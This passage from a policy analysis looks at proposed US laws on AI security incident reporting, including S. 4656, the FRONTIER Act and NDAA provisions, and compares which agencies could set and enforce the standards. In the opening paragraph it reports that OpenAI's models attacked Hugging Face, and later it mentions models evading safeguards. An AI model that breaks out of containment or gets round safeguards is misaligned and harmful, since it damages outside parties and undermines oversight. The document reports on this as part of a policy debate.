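Several other measures, including the FRONTIER Act, do not depend on a defence contract. Kelley reported that Representative Subramanyam wanted the act to cover containment (measures that keep a model inside its test environment) because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Such a rule would have to apply wherever a company tests its models, since the danger to an outside victim is the same whether or not the military buys the models.

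Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department. PYMNTS reports that the draft also covers many other issues, and that the sponsor of a separate reporting bill thought the requirement would be more likely to win bipartisan support in a bill of its own. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) also addresses incident tracking.

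The White House prefers voluntary cooperation from developers. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework under which they could choose to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare noted that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argued that the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI had created a licensing system in practice. Those restrictions could also have put pressure on developers to join the voluntary framework.

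Early access serves a different purpose from the reporting bills. It lets testers find out what a new model can do before its public release, but not who could have stolen or altered it. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, also described by Basumallik and colleagues, had a different aim. It gave Hegseth and intelligence officials 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers.

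### What reached the 2027 defence bill

Sponsors of several of these proposals hoped to attach them to the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. On Fox, Banks described the reporting duty as bipartisan language he had worked on in that bill. By July, according to Basumallik and colleagues, both the House and Senate versions contained provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department, and on competition in AI procurement. Incident reporting within the department had therefore survived committee in both chambers.

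The text that the U.S. House of Representatives posted on 8 December contains one clearly relevant measure in its research title, the pilot programme in section 234. The pilot would try out a kind of software that searches for an AI system's sensitive data and checks who can access it. This could help the department protect its own systems, but none of the title's headings points to a duty on developers. The proposals about suppliers belong elsewhere in the bill. Jackson drafted his amendment for the acquisition title, and the House incident programme was part of the cyberspace title. The intelligence authorisation, Division F, is a natural place for new instructions to the NSA.

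The bill was not yet law at that point. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version on the same day. No provision binds the department or a supplier until both chambers pass identical text and the president signs it. Section 1513 of the previous year's law is already binding, so its unfinished framework matters more for now than any of the new bills.

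### Comparing the standard-setters

| Body | Expertise | Legal force | Reach | Independence | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | How the military uses each model | Strong, through contracts | Its suppliers | Weak: it is a customer and sometimes an opponent | High if each contract differs |
| National Security Agency | Foreign espionage | None for guidance | Any willing developer | Partial: it belongs to the department and uses Mythos | Low |
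| Commerce Department | Testing models, technical standards, exports | Strong over exports, limited over internal security | Potentially every developer | Better on contracts, but open to White House pressure | Moderate |
| Congress | General, with few technical staff | Strongest | Every developer | Not a party to the contracts | Depends on the law |
| Developers | Their own systems | None over a rival | Themselves | Weakest | Lowest |

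The Defense Department is best placed to enforce a standard because a company that wants its business has to accept its terms. It can also set different requirements for a model that drafts travel forms and one that helps choose targets. Its main weakness is that a developer can avoid its rules by declining military work.

The NSA has more relevant knowledge but no power to make a developer follow its advice. Companies might also hesitate to tell the agency about unrepaired flaws, since it hacks foreign systems and could exploit the same flaws there. Publishing guidance mostly avoids this problem because information flows from the agency to the developer, but collecting incident reports does not.

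The Commerce Department could set the standards. Its testers have studied how well frontier models can hack, and it deals with companies that sell nothing to the military. In June it restricted Anthropic's models without explaining why, which weakens the case for giving it this role, but a law could define the role more clearly and require the department to give reasons.

Congress is the only one of these bodies that can impose a duty on every developer and decide who enforces it. But it is slow, and a statute that named particular technical controls could soon be out of date. Basumallik and colleagues make this point in defence of section 1533, which leaves performance thresholds to the department, though they criticise Congress for leaving some of the section's main terms undefined. Congress does better when it sets requirements that change slowly, such as who must report, to whom and how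 fast, and lets officials revise the technical guidance without a vote.

Developers know the most about their own systems and can change them quickly. They can also quickly abandon a promise, as Anthropic did in February with its commitment on halting development. A developer bears the whole cost of its security spending, while military users and the public share the benefit, so even an honest company may spend less than the country would want.

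### Industry's objections

Industry lawyers complain most about vague definitions. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, calls the House programme's definitions "incredibly broad" because they reach beyond cyberattacks to harms that the draft does not define. A poor answer from a model might "materially" degrade a mission or only annoy the user, and a company that cannot tell the difference will either report everything or wait for legal advice. S. 4656 would partly remedy this by requiring the department to publish examples of reportable incidents within 90 days.

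Wiley also warns that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government if doing so exposes them to broad reporting. This is a fair criticism of the House programme, which covers only AI connected with the department's work, so a company could avoid it by holding a model back. The objection is weaker against S. 4656, where the duty covers a contractor's models whether or not it has shared them.

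The objection about duplication is harder to answer, because S. 4656 leaves every other reporting duty in place. After a theft, a developer could have to report to the Pentagon under its contract, to the Commerce Department under a law like Trahan and Obernolte's, and to the White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October. Its security staff would be filling in forms while the thief was still in the network. A single form shared by the agencies would remove most of this extra work. Defence contractors already know the 72-hour limit from the existing cybersecurity clause, and S. 4656 requires only what the company knows at the time, with updates later.

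Some in the industry would rather share information with one another. Banks and Senator Adam Schiff have proposed the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which would protect developers from antitrust claims when they share threat warnings. A trade group for software companies praised it for "maintaining strong antitrust protections", according to Capitol Releases. Such exchanges could spread news of an attacker faster than a government office would. But a company embarrassed by a theft could keep quiet, which would most harm customers who had no other way to find out. The two approaches are compatible, and Banks has sponsored both.

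Another risk is that if every large supplier described its security weaknesses to one office, a thief who obtained that office's records could use them against the whole American AI industry. S. 4656 would require procedures to protect trade secrets and information about vulnerabilities, but it would also require each report to go to at least six offices. The department could reduce the risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at the developer's premises, without keeping copies.

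### Whether the department can judge a supplier fairly

Under S. 4656, developers would send their first reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, a post held by Emil Michael. Had the bill been law in February 2026, Anthropic would have had to promptly report its security failures to the official who was negotiating against it. The bill would also let Hegseth decide which models it covers.

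The Banks–Gillibrand bill raises a similar problem, because it would require a supplier to list past occasions when its models evaded safeguards. The D.C. Circuit majority has already accepted a developer's openly stated restrictions as evidence of a supply chain risk. An official who wanted to exclude a company could use a list of its failures at least as effectively. Suppliers would know this, which could make them reluctant to classify a problem as "material".

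The House programme offers some protection by barring the department from taking action against a contract because of a good-faith report "alone". Wiley's lawyers point out that this is less than contractors may hope for. An official could cite the report together with a second complaint, which a department already in a dispute would have.

Defenders of the department can reply that a military user needs to know at once if someone has stolen or altered its model, even while suing the company that made it, and that sending the report to a neutral agency first would waste hours commanders might need. That is a good reason for the department to receive the facts immediately, but a much weaker reason to let the official who negotiates the contract interpret them.

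The rules for exclusions under section 3252 already separate these jobs by requiring the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. A reporting law could do the same by having the NSA's AI Security Center judge how serious an incident is and letting the developer respond before the department acts. The centre would still answer to Hegseth, so the separation would be incomplete. S. 4656 requires notice to the Armed Services committees, which both parties would see, and this would make it harder for him to overrule the centre without explaining why.
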